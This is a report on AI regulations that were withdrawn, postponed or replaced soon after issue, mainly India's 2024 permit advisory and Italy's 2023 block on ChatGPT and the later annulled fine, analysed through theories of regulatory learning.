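# Rapidly Reversed AI Regulations and What They Show About Regulatory Learning

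## What counts as a reversed AI rule, and how would we know that a regulator had learned?

Since 2023, several governments have issued rules on artificial intelligence (AI) and then withdrawn, postponed or replaced them, some within days and others over about two years. In this report, a reversed rule is one that was withdrawn, suspended, vetoed, repealed, annulled, postponed or heavily amended soon after it was issued or passed.

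| Issuer | Legal form | Date issued | Date reversed | Days elapsed | Kind of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority | Emergency order against OpenAI over ChatGPT | 30 March 2023 | 28 April 2023 | 29 | Lifting, after the company made changes |
| India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Advisory to online platforms | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 | 14 | Replacement by a milder advisory |
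| California's legislature | Bill (SB 1047) | 29 August 2024 (final passage) | 29 September 2024 | 31 | Governor's veto |
| Colorado | Statute (the AI Act, SB 24-205) | 17 May 2024 | 28 August 2025 | 468 | Postponement |
| European Union | Regulation (the high-risk rules of the AI Act) | 13 June 2024 | 19 November 2025 (proposal) | 524 | Postponement |
| US Commerce Department | Export rule on AI chips and models (the "diffusion rule") | 13 January 2025 | 13 May 2025 | 120 | Rescission, announced two days before compliance was due |
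| US Commerce Department | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | 9 April 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 96 | Promise to grant the licences |

The count starts when the text is adopted and ends at the first reversal. For the EU, it ends when the European Commission proposed the amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which was adopted only later. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Omnibus as widely disputed.

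The seven cases in the table are of different kinds. India's ministry issued an advisory, a notice telling companies how it interprets their existing duties, and its legal force was doubtful from the start. Italy's authority issued an emergency order against a single company under existing privacy law. California's SB 1047 dealt with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It passed both houses but was vetoed before becoming law, so the veto removed no existing duty. Colorado and the EU enacted their statutes, then moved the date on which duties would begin for high-risk systems, which are those used in decisions with serious effects on people, such as hiring or credit. The American export controls came from the executive branch, which could impose and lift them without a vote.

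The kinds of reversal also differ in how much of the rule remains. A veto leaves no rule. A postponement removes only the rule's effective date and leaves its text in place, so firms must still guess whether to prepare. A replacement keeps some duty in force. Italy's authority, for example, required changes from OpenAI before it let the service return.

The restrictions also differ in how far they took effect. Italy's order and the H20 licence requirement stopped activity while they were in force. India's advisory stood for two weeks. The other four never became binding on the people they were written for. A regulator can hardly learn from a rule's effects when there were none, so in most of these cases any learning had to come from firms' comments, legal advice, tests of the technology, or forecasts of compliance costs.

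### What it means for a government to learn

Political scientists were debating whether governments learn long before anyone regulated AI. Much of that debate goes back to Peter Hall's *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993), a study of British economic policy between 1970 and 1989. Hall defined social learning as "a deliberate attempt to adjust the goals or techniques of policy" based on past experience and new information. He counted a policy change that results from such an attempt as evidence of learning.

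Hall then distinguished three orders of policy change. Suppose a government pays a pension to relieve poverty in old age. Raising the pension changes a setting, which Hall called first-order change. Replacing the pension with another benefit changes the instrument, which is second-order change. Third-order change alters the goals themselves as well as the instruments and settings. Hall's example was Britain's move from Keynesian economics, under which governments promised to manage employment, to monetarism.

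The AI episodes include changes of setting, instrument and goal. A new start date for the EU's high-risk rules is a change of setting. India's ministry changed an instrument when it dropped its demand for permission and relied on labels and warnings. California also changed an instrument when it enacted SB 53, a law built mainly on disclosure, a year after the veto. The end of the diffusion rule comes closest to a change of goal, because a new administration prioritized selling American technology abroad over rationing it.

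In the British cases, a fairly closed circle of officials changed the settings and instruments of policy, but these changes never added up to a change of goals. A change of goals required policy failures that the old ideas could not explain, a shift in whom politicians treated as the authority on the economy, and eventually an election. Hall's largest example of learning therefore involved a change of government, so a rule that falls with such a change has not necessarily fallen for political reasons alone.

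Another political scientist, Peter May, classified learning by what is learned. *Policy learning and the public inquiry* (Stark 2019) describes two of the types from May's 1992 article. Instrumental learning is a new understanding of whether a policy tool or its implementation works, and the evidence for it is a redesigned tool. Social learning is a new view of the problem, and the evidence for it is changed beliefs about causes and changed goals or scope. May's "social learning" is much narrower than Hall's and closest to Hall's third order. May's remaining type, political learning, concerns tactics. Advocates learn which arguments and allies will get a proposal adopted. A legislator who discovers that a governor will veto one kind of AI bill, and writes another kind, has learned in this sense but may know no more about the dangers of AI than before.

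From here on, regulatory learning means a change in a regulator's rules or methods that follows from new information about the technology, the harm or the rule's own effects. Its opposite, political adjustment, is a rule change that follows from pressure or a change of government, without new information about the problem. May's tactical lessons, taken alone, count as political adjustment.

Hall warned against drawing too rigid a line between politics as learning and politics as a struggle for power, since the two are often intertwined. Dunlop and Radaelli (2018) go further in *Does Policy Learning Meet the Standards of an Analytical Framework*, treating bargaining as one of four ways governments learn. Each interest group brings the evidence that suits it, and as a by-product officials may hear a wide range of evidence. They warn that officials may also come to regard all of it as manipulated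 and stop listening.

So lobbying does not settle whether a regulator learned. A company that tells a ministry it cannot comply is applying pressure, but it may also be providing new information. If the company explains that no reliable test exists for the harm the rule names, even an official with nothing to fear from the company would have a reason to change the rule. A threat to leave the market is harder to classify as pressure or information, because the departure would itself be an effect of the rule. In that case, it matters whether the regulator checked the threat or simply gave in to it.

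### Why a first AI rule is likely to need changing

Three ideas explain why early rules on a new technology so often need correction. People tend to treat them as one, though they call for different remedies.

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law. In his introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), Andrew Askland observes that regulations often address a snapshot of a technology that is already outgrowing the rule's concepts. The EU's AI Act had this problem before it became law. The Commission proposed it in April 2021 on the model of European product-safety law, which assumes that a product has a specific purpose, but general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT don't have one. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis,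 Lasek-Markey et al., 2025) recounts that these models threatened to escape enforcement, and legislators had to add new provisions during negotiations.

David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Once the need is apparent, he wrote, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, explains that by then, groups with an interest in keeping the technology have formed around it and obstruct control. ChatGPT shows how quickly this can happen. Before its release in November 2022, a regulator could have set a condition without disrupting any users, but no regulator knew which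 condition to set. When Italy's authority acted four months later, it knew a little more about the service, but its order affected people who had begun to use ChatGPT in their work.

The Collingridge dilemma differs from the pacing problem, though Technology Liberation Front calls it, in a sense, a restatement of that problem. Faster lawmaking would narrow the gap in pace, but it wouldn't ease the dilemma and might worsen it, because a government that writes a rule faster knows less when it does so. A regulator that hurries to keep up should expect to get more of its rules wrong.

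Deep uncertainty, the last of the three, is a situation in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the model (how causes lead to effects), the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The definition follows one that researchers at RAND, an American research institute, published in 2003. An insurer facing ordinary risk does not know which houses will burn, but has a good idea of how many will and how fires start. The two sides of the dispute over SB 1047 had no such shared understanding. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, supported the bill. Yann LeCun, who had shared computing's Turing Award with them, opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, a leading researcher in computer vision. More data of the kind available in 2024 would not have resolved their disagreement, which was about both the model and values. They disagreed about whether future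 AI models could cause a catastrophe at all, and about how much harm to open research was worth accepting to prevent one.

Dunlop and Radaelli argue that who teaches a regulator in such a situation depends partly on whether society recognises a particular group as the authority. European governments planning the euro faced great uncertainty but could learn from the Delors Committee. Where no group has that standing, learning has to come from open argument among many parties, and its outcomes are hard to predict. AI policy, at least on catastrophic risk, is closer to the second case, and a regulator there can receive a great deal of new information without anyone agreeing on what it implies.

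### Four signs of learning

None of these works supplies a test for a reversed AI rule. The yardstick below borrows from several of them and belongs to none. It asks for four things that an outsider could observe:

1. Between issuing the rule and reversing it, the regulator obtained information it did not have before.
2. The rule changed in the direction in which that information pointed.
3. The institution recorded the lesson, in a form that people who were not there can use.
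4. Later results improved.

The first sign can be checked through dates and documents such as consultation replies, incident reports, test results or a legal opinion. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues trace the path such information should take under the EU's AI Act. Companies that build or use AI systems produce evidence about what works as they adapt to the law. Intermediate bodies, such as the Commission's AI Office and the national authorities, gather this evidence and pass it upward. The Commission then amends the rules or starts the process of amending them. Postponing a rule weakens this flow because companies that don't yet have to comply have less to report. Some information still emerges, since firms preparing for a deadline find out much about where the text is unclear. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues also argue that some legal uncertainty, within reasonable bounds, is necessary for learning,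 and that fixing the instruments too early can harm learning.

The second sign is needed because a government can investigate and reform without connecting the two. Thomas Birkland's *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* sorts official responses to disasters into five patterns. In only one does a thorough inquiry lead to matching changes, as when NASA began to inspect heat shields much more closely after the report on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. In the others, the government changes the law without inquiring, inquires only for show, makes changes that bear little relation to the investigators' recommendations, or receives a careful report and does nothing. Birkland calls the reports that serve mainly as rhetoric "fantasy learning documents". It is fair to be equally suspicious when a ministry announces that it has listened to industry.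 According to a 2007 review of Birkland's book *Lessons of Disaster*, policy actors learn, rather than merely change policy, when they take in what an event has revealed and purposefully apply it to designing better policies.

The record matters because organisations forget when people leave. Stark cites Barbara Levitt and James March's older argument that organisations learn by turning experience into routines, so that newcomers can learn the lesson without having lived through the events. After the earthquakes in Christchurch, New Zealand's government produced a manual, two field guides and training material for inspecting damaged buildings, and inspectors used the new system when an earthquake shook Wellington in 2016. For an AI regulator, the equivalent might be a published statement of reasons, a new requirement to consult before issuing an advisory, or a standing procedure for emergency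 orders, but not a minister's post on social media.

The fourth sign is the hardest to establish. Stark could look for it in an unusual set of cases, four public inquiries in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that were each followed by a crisis that tested the reforms. After the floods of 2007, a British inquiry led to a joint Flood Forecasting Centre. During the storms of the winter of 2013–14, the centre warned of a surge before the storm that caused it had formed, and officials mobilised before it arrived. About 11,000 properties flooded, but no casualties were recorded. Stark relied largely on 100 interviews, most of them with people who had staffed the inquiries or carried out their recommendations, though 15 outside experts served as a check. Nobody can say what the same storms would have done without the centre, but this is much better evidence than is yet available for any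 AI rule in the table, because floods recur and are easy to count. It is less clear what to count for an AI law meant to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened.

Hall would not have required the fourth sign. He noted that governments can draw the wrong lesson from experience and still have learned, just as a child can learn bad habits. The first three signs therefore bear on whether a regulator learned, and the fourth on whether the lesson was good. The fourth sign can also appear without the first, because results can improve by luck after a change that wasn't based on evidence.

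Measured this way, the number of days in the table is little evidence of whether a regulator learned. Birkland is right to distrust responses too fast to rest on new facts, but some facts take longer to discover than others. A ministry can discover in an afternoon that its notice has no legal basis, or that it covers small firms it never meant to reach. A two-week reversal could rest on a discovery like that, but not on evidence of whether hiring software discriminates less under a new law, which takes years to gather.

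Regulators may also learn only after they act. In what Dunlop and Radaelli call contingent learning, decision makers facing extreme surprise respond to a signal before they understand cause and effect, and only later work out what they did and why it helped or failed. Dunlop and Radaelli cite research that found this sequence in the euro crisis. An authority that blocks a chatbot and lifts the block a month later might be at the start of such a sequence, in which case the evidence of learning would be in its next few decisions.

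A quick reversal also doesn't show that the original rule was a failure. In the British budgets that Hall studied, governments routinely adjusted policy settings each year in light of experience. There is still a reversal cost, meaning what firms, the public and the regulator lose when a rule goes, including wasted compliance work and lost credibility. Askland, in the volume by Marchant and colleagues, stresses that law works partly by being predictable. But keeping a bad rule does harm too, and regulators who reversed more slowly may have discovered their mistake just as early. Dunlop and Radaelli point out that officials can change their minds while inertia, or someone with a veto, keeps the policy where it was. India's ministry could replace its advisory with another letter, but the European Commission could only propose an amendment, which the Parliament and the Council of member governments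 then had to adopt. The 524 days in the Commission's row run only to the proposal, and they don't show when officials in Brussels first concluded that the date had to move.

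## Why did India drop its permission requirement for AI models after two weeks?

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was "under-testing" or "unreliable". On 15 March it issued a replacement without that requirement. The most likely reason is that start-ups and technology companies objected to a permit that the ministry had no clear power to require and no procedure for granting. The ministry's own reasoning is harder to establish. The law firm AZB & Partners, in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), presumed that industry concerns were the cause. The lawyer Arya Tripathy, in *Analysis* (2024), pointed to public debate, and the law firm JSA, in *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of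 AI models*, pointed to ambiguities in the first text.

### From deepfakes to a permit

The government had started working on AI policy months earlier, through a slower process. In September 2023 it set up an advisory group on AI regulation, whose tasks included determining how to test and certify AI systems. In November MeitY asked a subcommittee to draft guidelines within six weeks. The Delhi High Court's order in *Chaitanya Rohilla versus Union of India* (2024), a case about deepfakes, reproduces both mandates. MeitY was also preparing a Digital India Act and, according to AZB & Partners, had indicated that it might amend its existing rules for platforms if the act took too long.

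Deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images made with AI, were the first issue to draw a quicker response from MeitY. The ministry told Parliament that existing law was adequate to deal with them, according to the legal publisher Chambers and Partners. On 26 December 2023, the ministry sent platforms an advisory reminding them of that law. Platforms were to tell users clearly which content the Information Technology Rules of 2021 prohibit, according to the media-law site IPRMENTLAW.

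Then, in February 2024, a dispute arose over Google's chatbot Gemini. When asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, Gemini replied, as quoted by the news site The Wire, that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". A general election was due to begin in April.

The advisory followed on 1 March. MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) states that platforms were failing in their existing duties and does not mention Gemini. The only evidence linking the advisory to the dispute is therefore its timing and a clause about bias and elections. The list of recipients adds little evidence, because the eight services named in Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024), including Google for Gemini and Microsoft for OpenAI, had also received the December advisory, before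 the dispute.

*Advisory by MeitY on Artificial Intelligence Deployment* (Dhameliya, 2024) names Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, among the founders who criticised the requirement. Start-ups warned that it could put them out of business before they had a working product, and that it would favour large firms with the staff to handle compliance.

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, replied on X that the advisory applied to significant, large platforms and not to start-ups. On 4 March his senior colleague Ashwini Vaishnaw went further and said it applied only to "significant social media intermediaries", which the 2021 rules define as social networks with at least five million registered users in India. But the advisory's text still covered "all intermediaries or platforms". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals,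 reports that this mismatch raised more questions about who had to comply.

### What went and what stayed

The table compares the duties in the 1 March text with those in its replacement. Its sources are AZB & Partners, JSA and Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries*.

| Duty | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for "under-testing" or unreliable models | Explicit government permission before deployment | Dropped |
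| Status report to the ministry | Within 15 days | Dropped, though compliance is still due at once |
| Label warning that a model's output may be wrong | Required, on top of permission | Required |
| Consent pop-up giving the same warning | Suggested | Suggested, or an equivalent mechanism |
| Bias, discrimination and threats to elections | Platforms must not permit them | Unchanged |
| Unlawful content | Platforms must ensure that AI does not let users share what the 2021 rules or the Information Technology Act forbid | Kept, and extended to what other laws forbid |
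| Possible deepfakes and misinformation | Label or permanent metadata showing the content's origin | Kept, and extended to whoever or whatever later altered the content |
| Telling users the consequences of sharing unlawful content | Required | Unchanged |

MeitY removed two of the eight duties and widened two others. The permit requirement was by far the heaviest duty because it would have let officials keep a product off the market, so the replacement was a real relief for developers. Many reports called the change a "withdrawal", but that word describes the permit clause better than the advisory as a whole. IAPP also says the second text expanded the penalties. That seems to be a misreading, because MeitY had already threatened prosecution under the act and other criminal statutes on 1 March.

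MeitY cancelled the status reports the day before they were due on 16 March, giving up a chance to find out how the largest platforms were testing and labelling their models.

### Why lawyers doubted the permission requirement

Section 79 of the Information Technology Act of 2000 protects intermediaries, companies that store or transmit other people's content, from liability for that content if they observe due diligence. Section 87 lets the government make rules about what due diligence involves, which it did in 2021. Rule 3(1)(b) of the 2021 rules requires intermediaries to make reasonable efforts to keep users from sharing certain kinds of content, including obscenity, impersonation and misinformation. MeitY presented both advisories as explanations of duties that platforms already had.

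Some clauses had a plausible legal basis. Tripathy traces the duties on unlawful content and on warning users to Rule 3. But Tripathy argues that by requiring permission, MeitY was in effect creating a licensing system for AI, which nothing in the act empowered it to do, and that neither advisory cites the specific provision behind it. Vaishnaw said in early March that the first advisory was not binding. AZB & Partners concluded that the replacement was not binding either, because MeitY had not issued it under an applicable provision.

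Ignoring the advisory was still risky for a platform. In Tripathy's reading, a company that disregards it may also be breaching the due-diligence rules it interprets, which the government could enforce. A large platform risked losing its protection under section 79.

Even companies that wanted to comply would have struggled to work out how. Neither the act nor the rules define "platform". Tripathy points out that India had no testing standard, certification or recognised laboratory by which a model could count as tested, and no regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which firms test products with the regulator. Even the most widely used AI tools keep changing and make errors, so on a literal reading all of them were "unreliable". MeitY had not explained what applicants should submit or how officials would decide. The government had given its advisory group the tasks of testing and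 certification five months earlier, but MeitY issued the requirement without waiting for a standard to apply.

These gaps mattered less once the permit was dropped, but they remained. Whether a model needs a warning label still depends on whether it is "under-testing" or "unreliable". The advisory bans bias without defining it, and AZB & Partners note that Rule 3(1)(b) does not list biased content as unlawful. Tripathy doubts that anyone could comply fully with the ban, since bias can enter at any stage from design to deployment and some of it appears only in use. For example, most Indian languages give nouns a gender, so a method for finding gender bias in English will not carry over. Tracing a deepfake to its source is also difficult, and WhatsApp had already faced technical problems when asked to identify the origin of messages. JSA found a smaller inconsistency in the pop-up, which is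 supposed to obtain consent but in the advisory only gives a warning.

### Agility, or a vague duty to censor?

In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, Karthik Nachiappan (2024) sees the reversal as a sign of the government's "nimbleness and agility". In Nachiappan's view, officials want the economic benefits of AI and prefer to step in as problems arise, so they dropped a measure that threatened investment and kept broad guardrails against deepfakes. Nachiappan adds that regulatory confusion had not put off investors, citing the chipmaker Nvidia's partnerships with the Indian groups Reliance and Tata. But those partnerships date from September 2023, six months before the advisory, so they are not evidence of how firms responded to it.

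The digital-rights lawyer Apar Gupta criticised the replacement for keeping vague duties to censor. His objection has some force, because the new text kept the clause on bias and elections intact and expanded the one on unlawful content. In April, Google could not have determined from the new text whether Gemini's answer about Modi was forbidden. A cautious company might well have its chatbot refuse questions about politicians, even without an order from the ministry.

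The two readings are about different clauses, and both can be right. MeitY moved quickly on the permit, but it is less clear that it learned much in doing so. Over those two weeks, officials heard that founders believed the notice covered them and that nobody knew how to apply. If officials had not foreseen this, it was new information, but it concerned the drafting of the notice rather than the harms of AI. A short consultation beforehand would probably have revealed it.

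The missing start-up exemption also makes the reversal look less like a nimble correction. Ministers had announced the exemption by 4 March, and the ministry had eleven more days to write it into the new text. AZB & Partners observe that the text included none of the ministers' clarifications. The replacement still covered "all intermediaries or platforms", so a small company had only a post on X to suggest it was exempt.

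### Guidelines that advise against permits

The slower route eventually produced guidance that came close to rejecting the March permit. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a drafting committee and released on 5 November, advise regulators to avoid compliance-heavy requirements "unless deemed necessary", and give "mandatory approvals, licensing conditions" as examples. The committee saw no present need for a separate AI law. It recommended regulatory sandboxes with some legal immunity for participants, and a national database where companies could report AI incidents without fear of penalties.

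MeitY published the subcommittee's draft for public comment in January 2025 and, after stakeholders asked for more time, extended the deadline to 27 February, according to Adgully's *MeitY extends deadline for AI governance guidelines feedback*. It received more than 2,500 submissions. Abhishek Singh, a senior MeitY official, said the government formed a second committee to review them, according to Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025).

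The subcommittee behind the draft had existed since November 2023, almost four months before MeitY asked for permits. The failed advisory therefore seems to have interrupted a process already under way rather than prompted this change of method.

The committee also found it unclear how the legal definition of an intermediary applies to systems that generate content themselves, and thought that section 79 probably does not protect many of them. If so, MeitY had used both advisories to threaten some chatbot makers with the loss of a protection they may never have had. The committee recommended amending the act to settle the matter.

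The Guidelines do not mention the March 2024 advisories. Neither do the passages that the Delhi High Court reproduced from a November 2024 status report, although MeitY lists its research projects and committees on deepfakes in them. Mondaq, a legal-news service, reports that MeitY described a later advisory on removing prohibited content as a continuation of its advisories of 26 December 2023 and 15 March 2024. The ministry has therefore treated the 15 March replacement as still current, but none of these documents records why it dropped the permit requirement. A new MeitY official could read the advice against licensing without learning that the ministry had once tried it.

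MeitY still issues advisories. On 29 December 2025 it sent platforms another, about obscene and unlawful content, and told them to review their compliance immediately. NE Herald reports that this one expressly invoked section 79.

### From an advisory to binding labels

The duty to label synthetic media did become law. On 22 October 2025, MeitY published draft amendments to the 2021 rules and invited comments until 6 November, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates. The draft, MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), cites section 87, the rule-making power that the advisories did not mention. Its wording shows that the duty came from the advisory of 1 March 2024, since both use the phrase "permanent unique metadata or identifier, by whatever name called".

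The draft covered any artificially made or altered information that reasonably appeared authentic, including text. A visible label had to fill at least 10% of the display, and an audio label had to run through the first 10% of a recording. Nasscom, which represents India's software industry, and other bodies complained that the draft was too broad and might not be technically feasible.

MeitY issued the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. According to JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026), they apply only to audio and visual material that could pass for a real person or event. They exempt routine editing, good-faith educational and research material, and tools that only improve accessibility or translation. They replace the 10% threshold with a requirement that labels be prominent and easy to notice, and they require permanent metadata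 only as far as technically feasible. JSA infers that the consultation probably produced these changes, since they match what industry had asked for. On 26 February, MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected the rules, which had cited only the new code of criminal procedure where they should also have cited the penal code.

Other parts of the final text became stricter. Companies whose tools can create synthetic media must now take technical measures to stop users from making unlawful material, such as non-consensual sexual images or deceptive depictions of real events. JSA's list of prohibited categories does not include bias, so these rules did not adopt the advisories' clause on it. MeitY also cut the time for obeying certain official takedown orders from 36 hours to three. The October draft did not include this change, so people who commented on the draft had no chance to object to it.

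## What did Italy's block on ChatGPT achieve, and what survived in court?

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT on 30 March 2023 and within a month had obtained most of the changes it wanted from OpenAI. It fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but the Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 because the case by then fell under the jurisdiction of Ireland's regulator. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, and it did not rule on the block because OpenAI's appeal concerned the 2024 decision.

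### A leak, then an order

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It could also expose paying subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their cards. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later imposed the fine, the leak lasted nine hours and involved 1.2% of the subscribers active in that time. OpenAI counted 440 people in Italy who might have been affected. It fixed the fault the same day and reported it within the 72 hours allowed by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. But it reported to the Irish authority, because it was about to open an Irish subsidiary, and the Garante learned of the leak from the press.

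Ten days after the leak, the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. He used an emergency procedure that let him act alone. Il Foglio (2023) explained that the order would lapse unless the authority's four-member board confirmed it within a month, which the board did on 8 April. The order legally restricted data processing rather than banning ChatGPT, but a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI cut off access from Italy.

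*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four faults on which the order rested. OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT gave out false information about people. OpenAI also had no age check, although its own terms excluded children under 13.

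None of these faults concerned the leak, which had only drawn the Garante's attention to a service launched four months earlier. On 4 April, five days after the order, the Garante sent OpenAI its detailed questions about how ChatGPT worked. Acting before asking questions fits what Dunlop and Radaelli call contingent learning.

### Access in exchange for changes

OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April, spoke to the board by video on 5 April, and then asked the Garante to revoke the order. The board agreed only to suspend it. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, and the suspension would begin once OpenAI had met the first seven. The 2024 decision records what the company did about each.

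| Condition | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A notice telling users and non-users how it trains models on their data | 30 April | Published a privacy policy and help pages about training |
| 2. A tool for non-users to object to that training | 30 April | Put a form for objections and deletion requests online |
| 3. A tool for correcting false personal data, or deleting it if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Said it was still researching correction, and took requests by email or through the same form |
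| 4. A link to the notice before sign-up, also visible to existing users on their return | 30 April | Added links to the home, login and sign-up pages, and a window for existing users |
| 5. Consent or legitimate interest, instead of contract, as the legal basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| 6. An easy way for users to opt out of training | 30 April | Offered an opt-out form |
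| 7. An age gate to exclude minors, based on the age they declare | 30 April | Turned away under-13s, but admitted those aged 13 to 17 who said a parent had agreed |
| 8. A plan for verifying ages | 31 May, for use from 30 September | Chose an outside firm, Yoti, to check ages |
| 9. An information campaign in all the main media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Placed an interview and notices in newspapers without prior agreement |

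The fifth condition refers to legitimate interest, a ground on which a company may process data without consent unless people's rights outweigh its own interest.

On 28 April, OpenAI told the Garante that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day. The Garante had made OpenAI's compliance a trigger, an event named in advance that tightens, loosens or starts a rule. It also reserved the right to intervene again, urgently if necessary, should the changes prove inadequate. Unlike India's ministry, the Garante obtained changes to the product in return for access to its market.

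The Garante accepted less than it had asked for. OpenAI had no dependable way to correct false statements about people, and its age gate let in teenagers whom the order, read literally, would have excluded. The Garante seems to have expected some difficulty with correction, since the third condition allowed deletion where existing technology made correction impossible.

Some of the changes were also not entirely new. OpenAI said users had been able to opt out of training since ChatGPT's launch, at first by contacting support and from February 2023 through an online form. The changes did more for people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data OpenAI had collected from the web. At a hearing in April 2024, the company confirmed that it had offered them no opt-out until the Garante intervened.

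The last two conditions fell due after the service had returned, when the Garante had less leverage. OpenAI still took the age-verification plan seriously, proposing five methods in May, including Italy's public digital identity system, and choosing Yoti to run the checks in September. After a short trial, OpenAI settled on three checks: a selfie from which software estimates age, a scan of an identity document, or a small temporary charge to a credit card. Yoti would tell OpenAI only the result.

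The information campaign went badly. On the day of the deadline, *La Repubblica* ran an interview with OpenAI's technology chief, Mira Murati, and OpenAI bought space in that paper and *La Stampa*. Three days later the Garante expressed "strong opposition" because OpenAI had not agreed any of this with the regulator. OpenAI then offered messages on television and radio. In June, the Garante replied that the plans fell short of its expectations and refused to let the company use its logo. OpenAI later blamed the dispute on a misunderstanding and said that it had no marketing department at the time.

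### What the fine was for

The Garante had kept its investigation open. It notified OpenAI of its charges on 26 January 2024, reached its decision on 2 November and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026), published it on 20 December. The fine came to about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023, and had three parts:

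- €9 million for failing to identify a legal basis for training before launch, to inform people properly and to check ages
- €5.68 million for the information campaign
- €320,000 for failing to report the leak to the Garante

The leak that started the case accounted for about 2% of the fine, and the dispute over publicity for more than a third. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

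OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview and had not expected it to become a popular consumer service. It said the GDPR began to apply only once people in Europe had discovered ChatGPT and started using it as a service. The Garante answered that the law applies from the moment a company offers a service to people in the EU, whether or not the service succeeds. By that measure OpenAI was late, because the first draft of its legitimate interest assessment dated from 24 February 2023, almost three months after the launch.

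When the Garante blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, it found no proper legal basis for the training, but in 2024 it found only that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen one in time. It left Ireland to decide the charge about false information and whether legitimate interest can justify training a model on people's data, and it dropped a charge about children's consent. Even if the court had upheld the whole decision, the case would not have settled whether a company may train a language model on personal data taken from the web.

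The court suspended the fine on 21 March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. OpenAI's appeal had automatically suspended the order to run a new campaign.

### How the one-stop-shop took the case out of Italy's hands

The GDPR gives companies that operate across the EU a single main regulator, an arrangement known as the one-stop-shop. It works as follows:

1. By default, each national authority enforces the GDPR on its own territory.
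2. If a company has an establishment in the EU and its processing affects people in several member states, the authority in the country of its main or only establishment becomes the lead authority.
3. The lead authority takes the binding decision, and must involve the other authorities concerned.
4. If the company has no establishment in the EU, there is no lead authority, and each national authority can act against it separately.
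5. Even where there is a lead authority, another one may handle a purely local case or take provisional measures in an emergency. It may also act if the lead authority decides not to take the case.

OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU when the Garante blocked ChatGPT, so the Garante could act on its own. The company had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, but the Irish authority did not formally recognise it as OpenAI's EU establishment until 15 February 2024. The Garante had notified OpenAI of its charges 20 days before that recognition and would not reach a decision for more than eight months after it.

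The GDPR does not specify what happens to a case when a company acquires an establishment halfway through. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, had advised in a 2019 opinion that a pending case should move to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already taken a final decision. The Garante believed that this applied only to continuing violations. It therefore sent Ireland the charge about false information, which it considered continuing, and kept the charges about violations it considered finished, such as the failure to report the leak.

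The dispute was partly about the word "mainly" in the 2019 opinion, which describes its questions as concerning "mainly" continuing violations. Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that "mainly" does not mean "only", because a company is just more likely to acquire an establishment during a violation that lasts. The judge also objected that, under the Garante's approach, a court would have to examine the violations before it could know whether the authority had the power to punish them. Other national authorities had already handed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

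OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal, several of which denied the violations or challenged the size of the fine. A court has to settle an authority's competence before the merits, so once the judge had accepted the first ground, on competence, she did not need to rule on the other nine. Each side bore its own costs because the legal questions were new. The law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, which represented OpenAI, announced that the court had annulled the decision "in its entirety", without mentioning that the ruling was only about competence.

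By the court's reasoning, the Garante would have kept its competence over the case if it had reached a final decision before 15 February 2024. It issued its emergency order ten days after the leak, but took another 19 months to reach the decision that the court overturned.

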